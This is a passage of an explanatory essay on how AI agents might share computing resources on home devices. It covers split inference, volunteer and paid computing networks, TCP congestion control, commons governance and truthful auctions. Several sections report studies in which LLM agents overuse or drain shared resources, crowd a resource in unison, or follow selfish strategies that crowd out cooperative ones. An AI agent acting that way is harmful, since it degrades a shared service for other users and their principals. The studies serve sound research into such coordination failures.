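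*Distributed Resource Selection for Self-Organising Cloud-Edge Systems* (Renau, Ullah and Hart, 2025) adapts the bundle version to place software on cloud servers and on edge machines, which are smaller computers near the users. Each application had up to five parts, and the auction scored machines on price, energy, bandwidth and delay. The paper compares the auction with a central program that tried every valid combination, and with first-fit, a faster central method that builds combinations from the first suitable offers it finds.

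With 15 groups of machines, the exhaustive program took 81 seconds per application on average and over an hour in the worst case. The auction took about a tenth of a millisecond and usually reached the same allocation. In the runs with 12 groups, the two methods' costs differed for 5 of 50 applications. First-fit failed to place about 30% of the applications in these small tests. With 1,000 applications and 3,000 groups of machines, the auction took a median of 13.9 seconds, and first-fit didn't finish in a reasonable time.

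These results are good evidence that consensus auctions can find sensible allocations, but weaker evidence that central scheduling is slow, because neither central method resembles what a company would use. Google's Borg, for example, schedules work across thousands of machines in under a second. A real auction would also be much slower than the reported tenth of a millisecond, which is less time than a single message takes to cross the internet between two homes. Renau and colleagues generated all the machines and applications at random, and they did not test any scenario in which a machine was removed after it had won.

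Machines can also learn a placement policy by trial and error. John (2026), in *Decentralized Task Scheduling in Distributed Systems*, gave each of 100 simulated machines a small neural network that made decisions from local information. The average task took 30.8 seconds, 15.6% less than the 36.5 seconds under random placement. Each network needed only about 100 kilobytes of memory, so a phone could easily run one. But random placement is a weak baseline, and the workload followed statistics from one of Google's own clusters, where machines don't become unavailable because their owners want to use them.

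A simulation by He, You and colleagues (2026) gives some idea of how much coordination helps agents in particular. In *Workflow-Aware Communication and Computation Scheduling for Mobile Edge AI Agents*, a central scheduler at a mobile base station divided radio capacity and a nearby server's computing power among agents on up to 20 devices. Because agents' later steps aren't known in advance, the scheduler had to estimate how much work remained in each job.

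This scheduler helped most when the network was crowded. When one job arrived per second, it did no better than a standard rule that favours important jobs with little work left. Both had an average delay of 3.08 seconds, weighted by importance. At six jobs per second, the new scheduler's delay was 9.23 seconds, about 26% less than the standard rule's 12.44. Equal sharing was about twice as slow as the new scheduler at that load. But equal sharing was better for the slowest jobs at the default load of four jobs per second, where the slowest 1% had weighted delays of at least 15 seconds, compared with at least 26 under the new scheduler.

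### Models too large for one device

Home machines often lack the memory for a large language model. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The model occupies about 38 GB when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, while a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory.

Memory also limits speed. To produce one token, the machine has to read essentially the whole model from memory, so the maximum number of tokens per second is roughly the memory's speed divided by the model's size. An Apple M4 Max reads 400 GB per second and could produce 10–11 tokens per second, which is fast enough for one person to read along. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, could produce about 90, but it costs roughly twenty times as much and uses roughly forty times the power.

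Two 24 GB gaming cards in separate machines could hold the 38 GB model between them. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The first machine runs the lower layers and sends the intermediate result to the second. The second runs the upper layers, chooses a token and sends it back. The first machine can't start on the next token until it receives this one, so every token requires a round trip over the network.

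*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models over Wide-Area Networks* (2026) tested such a split by dividing models with 7 and 12 billion parameters between a local RTX 3090 and a rented data-centre GPU. The round trip over the public internet took 78–85 milliseconds. At 80 milliseconds, a pair of machines can't exceed 12.5 tokens per second, however fast their GPUs are.

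If both cards read memory at 1,000 GB per second, reading the 38 GB model takes 38 milliseconds per token in total, which allows about 26 tokens per second when the machines are side by side. An 80-millisecond network round trip raises the time to 118 milliseconds and cuts the speed to about 8.5 tokens per second. Speculative decoding reduces this loss. A small model on the first machine predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one round trip. If each trip yielded three tokens on average, the limit set by network delay alone would rise from 12.5 to 37.5 tokens per second.

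Home upload speeds matter most when the agent submits a long prompt. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the intermediate result for one token is about 8 kilobytes, which a 20-megabit upload connection can send in about 3 milliseconds. But the first machine has to send an intermediate result for every token of the prompt. For 10,000 tokens, that is about 82 MB, which takes 33 seconds to send, while the text itself would take a fraction of a second. Agents often have long prompts because they include earlier steps and documents, so slow uploads delay them more than they delay someone asking a chatbot a short question.

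Compressing the intermediate results can help. *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing* (2025) applies this to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each split between a small computer with 16 GB of memory and a server GPU. The tests used real hardware but simulated the wireless connection with a mathematical model.

A split model also stops when any of its machines stops. Anderson cites studies in which desktops were available for volunteer work about 60% of the time. If their availability were independent, two such machines would both be up only 36% of the time, and four would all be up only 13%. Half of the 38 GB model takes about 25 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, so to replace a machine quickly, a network needs spares that already hold the same layers. A smaller model on one device avoids these problems where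 it can do the job.

### Networks already in use

Several companies now send computing jobs to idle consumer devices. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* covers Salad, an established platform in Utah, and two newcomers. Comben's *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* (2026) covers Acurast, which runs AI models, agents and other jobs on phones.

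| Network | Reported size | Origin of the figure | What hosts receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOINC | about 700,000 active devices with 560,000 GPUs | Anderson, who led its development, December 2018 | no payment for the work |
| Salad | more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active daily | Salad's own listing, reported by Tom's Hardware in September 2026 | payment |
| Acurast | more than 335,000 phones enrolled, about 40,000 fully active on an average day | the company and its co-founder, quoted by Comben in October 2026 | tokens |

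The figures show that large numbers of people are willing to lend their devices, but they measure different things. Only about 12% of Acurast's enrolled phones are fully active on a given day. The company claims that these active phones match the computing capacity of about 2,340 high-end servers, or one server for every 17 phones. Such totals are of little use for judging whether the phones can run jobs that need a lot of memory in one place.

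Far Labs, one of the newcomers, plans to split models across several home machines and claims a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. If that is the time per token, it would allow about 10 tokens per second. Evolving Edge distributes jobs with Ray, a framework also used in data centres. Both focus on smaller open-source models and isolate the customer's job from the owner's files. Far Labs relies on a central program to combine the partial results, so, like BOINC, it uses machines that belong to many people but coordinates them centrally.

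Tests with real phones have so far taken place in controlled settings. Comben describes a cluster of 20 retired phones at the University of California, San Diego, that handled the peak workload of a class of more than 75 students and graded their work faster than the university's usual cloud service. Scattered phones overheat, run out of battery and switch networks. Comben notes that giving them separate tasks is easier than splitting one task between them.

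An agent may also use a phone's internet connection rather than its processor. A company called Phase pays phone owners to relay agents' web traffic, because websites often block requests from data centres. The owners supply bandwidth, and their phones do very little computing.

### What a host earns and pays

Volunteer computing is cheap for scientists partly because the volunteers pay for the electricity. Anderson estimates that a typical large project spends about $100,000 a year for 1 petaFLOPS, a million billion calculations per second. He estimates that renting the same capacity from Amazon would have cost $42 million, based on a machine type far slower than today's rented GPUs. BOINC's averages imply that 1 petaFLOPS takes about 7,500 devices. If each used an extra 100 watts around the clock, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the volunteers would pay about $1 million a year, ten times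 what the project spends but far less than the Amazon bill.

Paid hosts need to earn more than their electricity costs, but reliable payout figures are scarce. A host can't expect to receive more than customers pay elsewhere, and the split-inference test used an RTX 4090 rented from a cloud provider for $0.59 an hour. Tom's Hardware's joke that the startups would pay "something close to minimum wage" therefore can't be meant literally for a single GPU.

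Suppose a gaming PC uses 500 watts when working and 80 watts when waiting, and electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour of work costs 15 cents and an hour of waiting costs 2.4 cents. If the PC is on all day but has paid work for only 6 hours, the electricity costs about $1.33, so the host has to earn 22 cents per paid hour to break even. If a marketplace charged half of the $0.59 price and passed three quarters of that to the host, the host would almost exactly break even. The host would make money if the PC was going to be on anyway or if electricity was cheaper, but would lose money if there was less work, even before counting wear on the machine.

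A phone uses much less power. At 5 watts, running it continuously would cost about $13 a year at the same electricity price. But Acurast doesn't promise hosts a fixed payout. Hosts compete for newly issued tokens, and their share depends partly on how many tokens they have committed to the network. Customers don't pay hosts directly, so a host's income depends on the token's price as well as on demand for the phone's work.

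## Sharing by self-restraint, and what happens when demand exceeds capacity

Owners of home devices can refuse work, but the agents must still decide how much to request. When their requests together exceed capacity, a state called overload, one remedy is for every agent to cut its own demand. The internet, the largest working example of allocation without an operator, has divided its links this way since the late 1980s.

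### How senders share an internet link

Data crosses the internet in packets. A router that receives packets faster than it can forward them puts them in a queue, and discards new arrivals when the queue is full. The sender resends any packet that the receiver doesn't acknowledge in time.

In October 1986, resent data nearly stopped parts of the network. Data flow between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Senders mistook slow acknowledgements for lost packets and sent copies. The copies lengthened the queues, which delayed further acknowledgements and caused more copies. Engineers call it congestion collapse when a line is busy but much of what it carries is duplicates.

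Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, and Michael Karels of the university responded by changing TCP, the software that manages most internet connections. Under their rule, a sender raises its rate by a fixed amount per round trip as long as its packets arrive, and halves the rate when one is lost. The rule, called additive increase and multiplicative decrease, works without information about the link's capacity or how many others are using it.

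Suppose two senders share a link that carries 100 megabits per second, and one starts far ahead.

| Moment | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| After the first back-off | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Link full again | 62.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| After the second back-off | 31.25 | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| Link full again | 56.25 | 43.75 | 12.5 |

While their rates grow, both senders add the same amount, so the difference stays constant. Each back-off halves both rates, and so the difference too. If the senders instead backed off by subtracting a fixed amount, sender 1 would stay 50 ahead forever.

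The example assumes that both senders detect every loss and have equal round-trip times. A connection with a 20-millisecond round trip adds its increment five times as often as one with a 100-millisecond round trip, so it ends up with a larger share. CUBIC, a widely used version of TCP, reduces this advantage by basing growth on the time since the last loss.

### What the senders jointly maximise

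In 1998 the mathematician Frank Kelly, with Aman Maulloo and David Tan, showed that senders following rules of this kind can solve an optimisation problem that none of them sees. Let x(s) be the rate of sender s, and let U(s) be its utility, meaning the value it gets from that rate. The problem is:

maximise Σ U(s), provided that the rates on each link add up to no more than its capacity.

Each link has a price that rises as the link fills. A sender adds up the prices along its route and adjusts its rate until one more unit of speed would be worth that sum. Lost or delayed packets can serve as the price, so senders don't have to pay money. If every sender does this and extra speed is worth less the more a sender already has, the rates settle where total utility is highest.

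Suppose two links of 90 megabits per second lie end to end. One long connection uses both, and each link also carries one short connection. If utility is the logarithm of the rate, the best allocation gives the long connection 30 and each short one 60. The price of each link is then 1/60. The long connection's total price is 1/30 because it uses both links, so it sends at only 30. Total traffic would be higher if the long connection got nothing, but its utility falls without limit as its rate approaches zero.

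Later researchers worked out that the original TCP rule implies a utility of roughly −1/x for connections with equal round-trip times, which would give the long connection about 37 in this example. No user chose that function, and TCP treats a hospital's urgent file and a film download the same if their connections behave alike.

If agents A, B and C all followed the TCP rule in sharing the pool of ten GPU-hours, they would drift towards equal shares and a total value of 33.3, compared with the best possible 44. Kelly's method also allows weights. With logarithmic utilities weighted 5, 3 and 2, the agents would get 5, 3 and 2 hours, and the total value would rise to 38. But C could claim a weight of 6 and get all 4 hours it can use, so agents need a reason not to overstate their weights, such as having to pay money for them.

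### What a sender gains by ignoring the rule

TCP's rule runs on the sender's computer, and the sender can change it. Suppose two senders share a link that carries 100 megabits per second, and sender 1 transmits at a constant 80. Sender 2 follows the rule. Each time it reaches 20, it loses a packet, drops to 10 and climbs again, so it averages about 15. If sender 2 also switches to 80, the link discards 60 of every 160 megabits, and each sender gets at most 50 through, with long queues and many retransmissions. If both followed the rule, they would do about as well with less waste, but neither can safely follow it alone.

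A sender can also gain without breaking the rule by opening more connections. TCP gives each connection a roughly equal share of a link's capacity, so a program with nine connections gets about 90% of the capacity if its neighbour has one.

The internet relies on voluntary restraint within enforced limits. Most people follow the rule because it comes with their operating system and they have little reason to replace it. Internet providers also limit how much a cheater can take, because they cap the speed of each subscriber's line.

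TCP automatically governs an AI agent's ordinary web traffic, but it doesn't limit how many jobs the agent starts or how often it calls a shared model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem like that of the agents that used up their organisation's daily credits, but here the agents are different users' assistants, which share one rate-limited service and can't negotiate or tell who the others are. Crawlers that collect training data for AI models have already caused a similar problem, taking down some small code-hosting sites by downloading too aggressively.

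### Guessing what the others will do

Economists and physicists have studied this problem in a simple form. In the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994, people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. If everyone expects an empty bar, everyone goes and their expectation proves wrong.

The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced this to the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) notes that if all players predict in the same way, they fall into repeating cycles or leave capacity unused. To succeed, players must act differently from one another, which is difficult for copies of one AI model.

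Agents can easily avoid all acting alike by choosing at random. If N agents want a resource that can serve C of them, each can request it with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. In large groups, a request rate somewhat below C/N makes overload rare. For example, if 100 agents share a resource that can serve 50, and each requests it with probability 40%, demand exceeds capacity in fewer than 2% of rounds.

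This works only if the choices are independent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives the variance of total demand as Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where N is the number of agents, p is the request rate and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. In the 100-agent example, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9. If demand still follows a bell curve, it would exceed capacity in about a quarter of rounds.

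### Johnson's experiment with small models

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested seven agents competing for a resource with a capacity of 1 to 6. The agents ran on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, so two agents shared a model. In each round, a model received the recent demand figures as a string of digits and predicted the next one. Code outside the model turned the prediction into a probability that demand would fit within capacity. Each agent had a disposition, a number that determined whether it tended to follow its model's forecast or do the opposite. A weighted coin flip then decided whether the agent requested the resource.

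Johnson compared five populations:

- identical agents that request at random with probability C/N
- identical models whose dispositions adapt to rewards
- different models without adaptation
- different models with adaptation
- different adapting models that also form groups with agents of similar disposition

He calculated the results for the two identical populations and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. The curves crossed near a capacity of half the population. Below that point, the random agents caused the least overload, while above it the two most elaborate populations did best and almost never overloaded the resource. The crossover also appeared with 11 and 15 agents. When capacity was scarce, grouping reduced overload because it limited how many agents moved together. The reduction was about 12 percentage points at a capacity of 2.

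At a capacity of 1, the population with groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time. This was possible because an agent that holds back during an overload also counts as a winner. Only 8.5% of rounds were free of overload, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points came from not using the resource, which would be of little use to an agent that needed the GPU.

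The scoring even favours overload. With a capacity of 1, one request produces one winner and six losers, while two requests produce five winners. Agents that adapt to this score have no clear reason to learn to share the resource well.

The random agents also have a large advantage in the comparison because they start with the correct request rate. At a capacity of 1, each requests the resource with probability 1/7, which would overload it in about 26% of rounds. The other agents never learn the capacity, although the outside code uses it to interpret their forecasts. Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should give the vehicles identical, cheap software. That advice works only if somebody gives the software the ratio of stations to vehicles and updates it when either number changes.

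The agents also differ greatly from agents that plan tasks for people. GPT-2, one of the models, dates from 2019, and none of the models reasoned about the game. Rules in the code outside the models produced the grouping, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups on their own. His experiment is reasonable evidence that the ratio of capacity to population matters, but weak evidence that intelligence makes overload worse.

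### The same game with commercial models

Mori and Johnson gave commercial models a similar game and told them the capacity and the number of players. Groups of four agents shared a resource with a capacity of two. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, in 53.8%. Agents making requests at random at the correct rate would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

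However, the prompts told the agents to maximise their own winnings, and the random baseline doesn't account for this. If four self-interested players choose independently at random, requesting and holding back are equally likely to win when each player requests about 65% of the time. The resource then overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as such players, so only the larger models' result needs further explanation, such as similar reasoning about the same recent history.

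That result is uncertain too. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs varied personality prompts and methods of adding randomness along with model size, so size may not be the cause. Personality prompts alone made a large difference. In groups of three with a capacity of 1, cautious agents caused overload in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

The figures for the larger models are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from the four-agent runs in a category whose members requested during an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. If these runs produced the 72.5% overload rate, each overloaded round must have had requests from at least three of the four agents. The average agent would then have requested during an overload in at least 54% of rounds, which is too high for the category's average even if its other members never requested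 during an overload.

### How one shared message can crowd a resource

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) provide better evidence in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 agents, all using GPT-5.4 mini, choose repeatedly between two identical roads. Travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the fraction of agents on the road, so if the agents split evenly, each trip took 60 minutes. Choosing between two equally good pools of machines would pose the same problem. Each agent saw its own recent travel times, and the researchers varied the daily announcement.

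| Announcement | Typical average time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | swung between roads, less violently |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes | stayed near an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many might follow it | 95 minutes | about 96% stayed on one road |

Judging by the reasons the agents gave, nearly every agent with the warning avoided the emptier road because it expected the others to go there. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its time from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. None of the ten groups escaped this state in 100 rounds.

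People handled the same warning much better. Six groups of 20 people who received it averaged about 62 minutes, and six groups who saw only yesterday's times did equally well. This fits earlier laboratory work on market-entry games. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) reports that the number of entrants in those games settles near capacity even though individuals remain hard to predict. In the road game, some people regularly followed the tip and others avoided it just as regularly. Among 100 GPT agents in groups of the same size, 98 followed it less than a tenth of the time.

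The warning's effect varied between models, adding only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut its time under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road even without the warning when it used its default reasoning, so more reasoning doesn't reliably help or harm. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined different AI models, so their results don't show whether variety alone solves the problem.

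Ezaki and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In groups of 20 agents, the average fell from 71 minutes to 65 when only 5 agents received the tip and warning and the rest saw the previous day's times. A service that publishes how busy its machines are could similarly send different messages to different agents, though somebody has to control the announcements.

Averages can also hide who bears the delay. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's travel time averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. If those had been waiting times for computing, the principals of the 15 agents would have borne nearly all the delay.

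### Overuse that destroys the resource

A road recovers from overload when the traffic clears, but overuse does lasting damage to some other resources, which is the subject of the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herdsman who puts another animal on a shared pasture gets its full value but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Suppose five agents share a service, and an extra request is worth 1 to the agent that sends it but causes delays that harm the group by 2, spread evenly. The sender gains 1 and loses 0.4, so it sends the request, although the group has a net loss of 1. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone, and that the remedy must be private ownership or some form of coercion.

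Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim to test whether AI agents fall into this trap. In one scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. The other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

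The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most of the others never did. Without communication, the four more successful models overused the resource by about 22% more. Telling agents what would happen if everyone exceeded the sustainable amount extended survival by four months on average. But adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit reduced GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3%.

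These models are now old, but newer ones still overuse resources in some settings. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had groups of four GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Grok 4.3 agents share an energy reserve that refilled over time. Each agent was instructed to keep its own electricity running and couldn't communicate with the others. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was at or below the maximum refill rate, and drained it when demand was higher.

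Hardin's argument doesn't fully explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued the next round's service at 95% of the current round's. The agents instead damaged their own future supply, as very impatient users would.

Unlike an overfished stock, a crowded machine has the same capacity tomorrow, and leaving it idle for an hour saves nothing for later. These experiments are more relevant to the supply of machines over months. If agents run volunteers' laptops hot and slow down their games, the volunteers leave, and the pool shrinks for everyone.

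### Larger groups and selfish instructions

Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups by having each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The programs played the games without further calls to the model, so hundreds could play together. The team generated 9,216 strategies with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, half from prompts that favoured the group and half from prompts that favoured self-interest.

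The strategies played three games. In the first, players could pay into a fund that benefited everyone. In the second, they could prevent a disaster only if enough of them contributed. In the third, they harvested a resource that grew back. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users whose agents earned more.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
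|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

The scale runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. In groups of 64, selfish strategies made up at least 81% of the population in every game.

Part of the decline occurs because each player's return on a contribution shrinks as the group grows. The common fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Similarly, when more agents share a real pool, each bears less of the congestion it causes. Some small groups consisted entirely of cooperative strategies and earned enough for others to copy them.

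Prompting agents to cooperate wasn't always enough either. In groups of 64 agents sharing the renewable resource, Gemini's strategies reached only about half the possible welfare, even when all of them came from a cooperative prompt.

The simulation leaves out conversation, reputation, punishment and any reason for users to keep an agent other than its earnings. Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning about where imitation can lead, rather than a forecast. The results also show why an agent can't rely on its own good behaviour. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that don't respect a shared resource quickly take more of it than those that do.

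### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed Hardin's conclusion by studying communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this easily, and the rule tied the size of each herd to its owner's land. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. Software agents can meet some of these conditions more easily than villagers could.

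| Condition | Can a pool of agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Yes, if someone issues accounts. An open network can't reliably count the people behind its agents. |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Yes. Software can set limits by machine, hour and battery level. |
| Users can help change the rules | Yes, though a principal may not know what its agent has agreed to. |
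| Monitoring by users or by people who answer to them | Partly. Records are cheap to keep, but each machine's owner can alter its records. |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Only if offenders can't return under new names. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Only if both sides accept the same judge. |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | This depends on laws and on the terms of service providers, rather than on the agents. |
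| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Yes. Households can form local pools, and those pools can join a federation. |

A federation can meet most of these conditions by agreement. An open network has difficulty meeting the first and fifth, and the others achieve little without them because nobody can tell who broke a rule or make a penalty last. The villagers Ostrom studied also expected to deal with one another for decades, whereas an agent may exist for only a few hours.

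Rehm (2026) tested rule-making by the agents themselves more directly in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, modifying GovSim so that agents could propose rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The simulation enforced every rule that passed, including catch limits, fines and the removal of members.

When the lake could support everyone, the share of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. With 40 runs in each condition, this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units raised the share to 27.5%, but the agents still had to pass laws to distribute it.

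The agents often proposed laws to reduce demand by removing a member, but they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the member. In a separate test, Rehm put versions of one removal law to a vote. Approval was 8% when the preview named an agent to be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. If a pool needs the power to exclude members, its members may therefore agree on the rule more easily before anyone knows whom it will affect.

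## Auctions that make truthful requests the best strategy

Self-restraint and voting can limit how much agents take, but they don't reveal whose work is worth most. Only C's principal knows that an hour is worth 2 to C. If the pool ranks jobs by declared value, C can get four hours for free by falsely declaring 6. An auction can charge for those hours, but it is hard to set the charge so that every agent does best by declaring its true value.

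A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports of their needs or costs into an allocation and payments. It is incentive-compatible, or truthful, if no agent can gain by misreporting. In the strongest form, truthful reporting is an agent's best choice whatever the others report, so agents don't have to predict one another's reports.

If winners pay what they declare, truthful requests aren't the best strategy. If A declares 5, it pays 35 for hours worth 35 and gains nothing. It could declare slightly more than 3, still go first, and pay only about 21. But A doesn't know B's figure, and if it guesses too low, B goes first.

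### The VCG payment

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, or VCG, takes its name from three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. The auctioneer collects declared values and chooses the allocation with the highest total. Each agent then pays the value that its presence costs the others:

payment = the others' best total without the agent − the others' total with it

Without A, B would get 6 hours worth 18 and C would get 4 hours worth 8, for a total of 26. With A present, B gets 3 hours worth 9 and C gets nothing, so A pays 26 − 9 = 17. Removing B would free 3 hours worth 6 to C, so B pays 6. Removing C would not change what A and B get, so C pays nothing.

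| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Value of its hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 9 | 17 | 35 | 18 |
| B | 41 | 35 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 44 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If C declares 6 instead of 2, it wins 4 hours, A drops to 6 hours and B gets none. The total value to A and B falls from 44 to 30, so C pays 14 for hours worth 8 to it and loses 6.

Understating doesn't help either. If A declares 3.1, it gets the same hours and still pays 17, because its own figure isn't used to calculate its payment. If it declares 2.5, B goes first and takes 6 hours. A gets 4 hours worth 20 and pays 8, so its gain drops from 18 to 12.

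The general proof is short. For any allocation, let v be the agent's true value, let S be the total that the others declare for their shares, and let H be the others' best total without the agent. The agent's gain is its value minus its payment:

v − (H − S) = (v + S) − H

The agent can't influence H, because H is calculated without it, so it wants the allocation with the highest v + S. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest declared total, which equals v + S if the agent declares its true values. A false declaration can't lead to a better allocation for the agent, and may lead to a worse one. This holds even if the others lie, since S is whatever they declare.

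An honest agent gains the amount it adds to the total (44 − 26 = 18 for A). That amount can't be negative, so an honest agent can't lose by joining. Payments can't be negative either, because the others can always do at least as well when one agent's hours become free.

The guarantee assumes that agents can pay. If A's principal set a spending limit of 10, A can't pay 17 and the proof no longer applies. The guarantee also assumes that agents know what the hours are worth to them, but an agent that can't predict how many steps its task will take may not know how many hours it needs.

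The 23 points would naturally go to the households that own the machines, but their agents are also the bidders, so a refund can give them a reason to misreport. Suppose the pool returns the points in equal thirds. If B declares 4 instead of 3, the allocation stays the same, but A's payment rises from 17 to 20 and B's share of the refund rises by 1. To keep the auction truthful, the pool must ensure that no agent's report affects its own refund.

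Agents can also profit by coordinating. If C declares 0 instead of 2, C loses nothing, since it wasn't going to win, but B's payment falls from 6 to 0. B could give C half the saving. VCG guarantees that an agent can't gain by lying alone, but the guarantee doesn't extend to such deals or to one principal bidding under several names.

### When the best allocation is hard to find

The proof depends on finding the exact best allocation. Ranking by value per hour finds it in the ten-hour pool because the hours are divisible, but many jobs are all-or-nothing. Suppose job D needs 6 of the ten hours and is worth 30 in total, while jobs E and F each need 5 hours and are worth 20. Ranking starts D and leaves 4 hours that neither E nor F can use. Running E and F instead would produce a total value of 40.

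If the auctioneer uses ranking to set both the allocation and the payments, D pays 40 for a job worth 30, because E and F would have gained 40 without D. D would do better to understate its value and lose, so honesty is no longer the best strategy, even though the payment formula is the same.

With three jobs, the auctioneer could check every combination. But each extra job doubles the number of combinations, and 50 jobs have about a quadrillion. Good shortcuts exist when jobs compete for a single resource, but when they need bundles of several resources, no known method is fast in every case.

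In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) prove that with essentially every reasonable approximation for auctions of bundles, VCG payments no longer make truthful bidding the best strategy. They propose letting bidders improve on the algorithm's result. For instance, E could point out that running E and F together would produce 40.

*A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) describes an exception. The auctioneer can fix a smaller set of allowed allocations before seeing any bids, then find the exact best one in that set. For example, the pool could sell its ten hours only as two blocks of five. The proof still holds because the auctioneer maximises over every allocation it allows. This wastes capacity, since an agent that needs two hours has to take five.

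### When the sellers have private costs too

So far, the ten GPU-hours have cost nothing to supply. In reality, lending a machine has a cost, which each household knows better than anyone else. Suppose an hour is worth 3 to B and costs a host 1. The trade should go ahead, and VCG can make honesty the best strategy for both sides. But this works only if B pays the host's cost of 1 and the host receives B's value of 3, so someone else has to supply the missing 2.

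Setting the price at 2, halfway between the host's cost and B's value, would make B's payment equal what the host receives. But the host could then raise the price to 2.5 by claiming a cost of 2, and B could lower it by understating its value. If either misreported by too much, they could lose a worthwhile trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when one buyer and one seller have independent private values, no mechanism is efficient, truthful and voluntary without an outside subsidy. This holds even under a weak form of truthfulness, in which honesty only has to be the best strategy on average when the other side is honest too.

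The theorem applies when it is uncertain whether the trade is worthwhile. If everyone knew that an hour costs a host at most 30 cents and is worth at least a dollar to every buyer, a fixed price of 50 cents would always work. A pool can estimate electricity costs fairly well, so it may sometimes be close to this easy case, but it can't easily measure how much an owner wants to use the machine themselves, for example to play a game.

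Where the uncertainty remains, a pool has to give something up. A fixed price of 2 keeps requests truthful and trade voluntary without a subsidy, but it blocks a trade in which the hour costs the seller 1 and is worth 1.8 to the buyer. The original theorem concerns a single object. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examines when efficient trade is possible between two parties with two assets, which in a pool might be GPU time and bandwidth.

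### When the bidders run the auction

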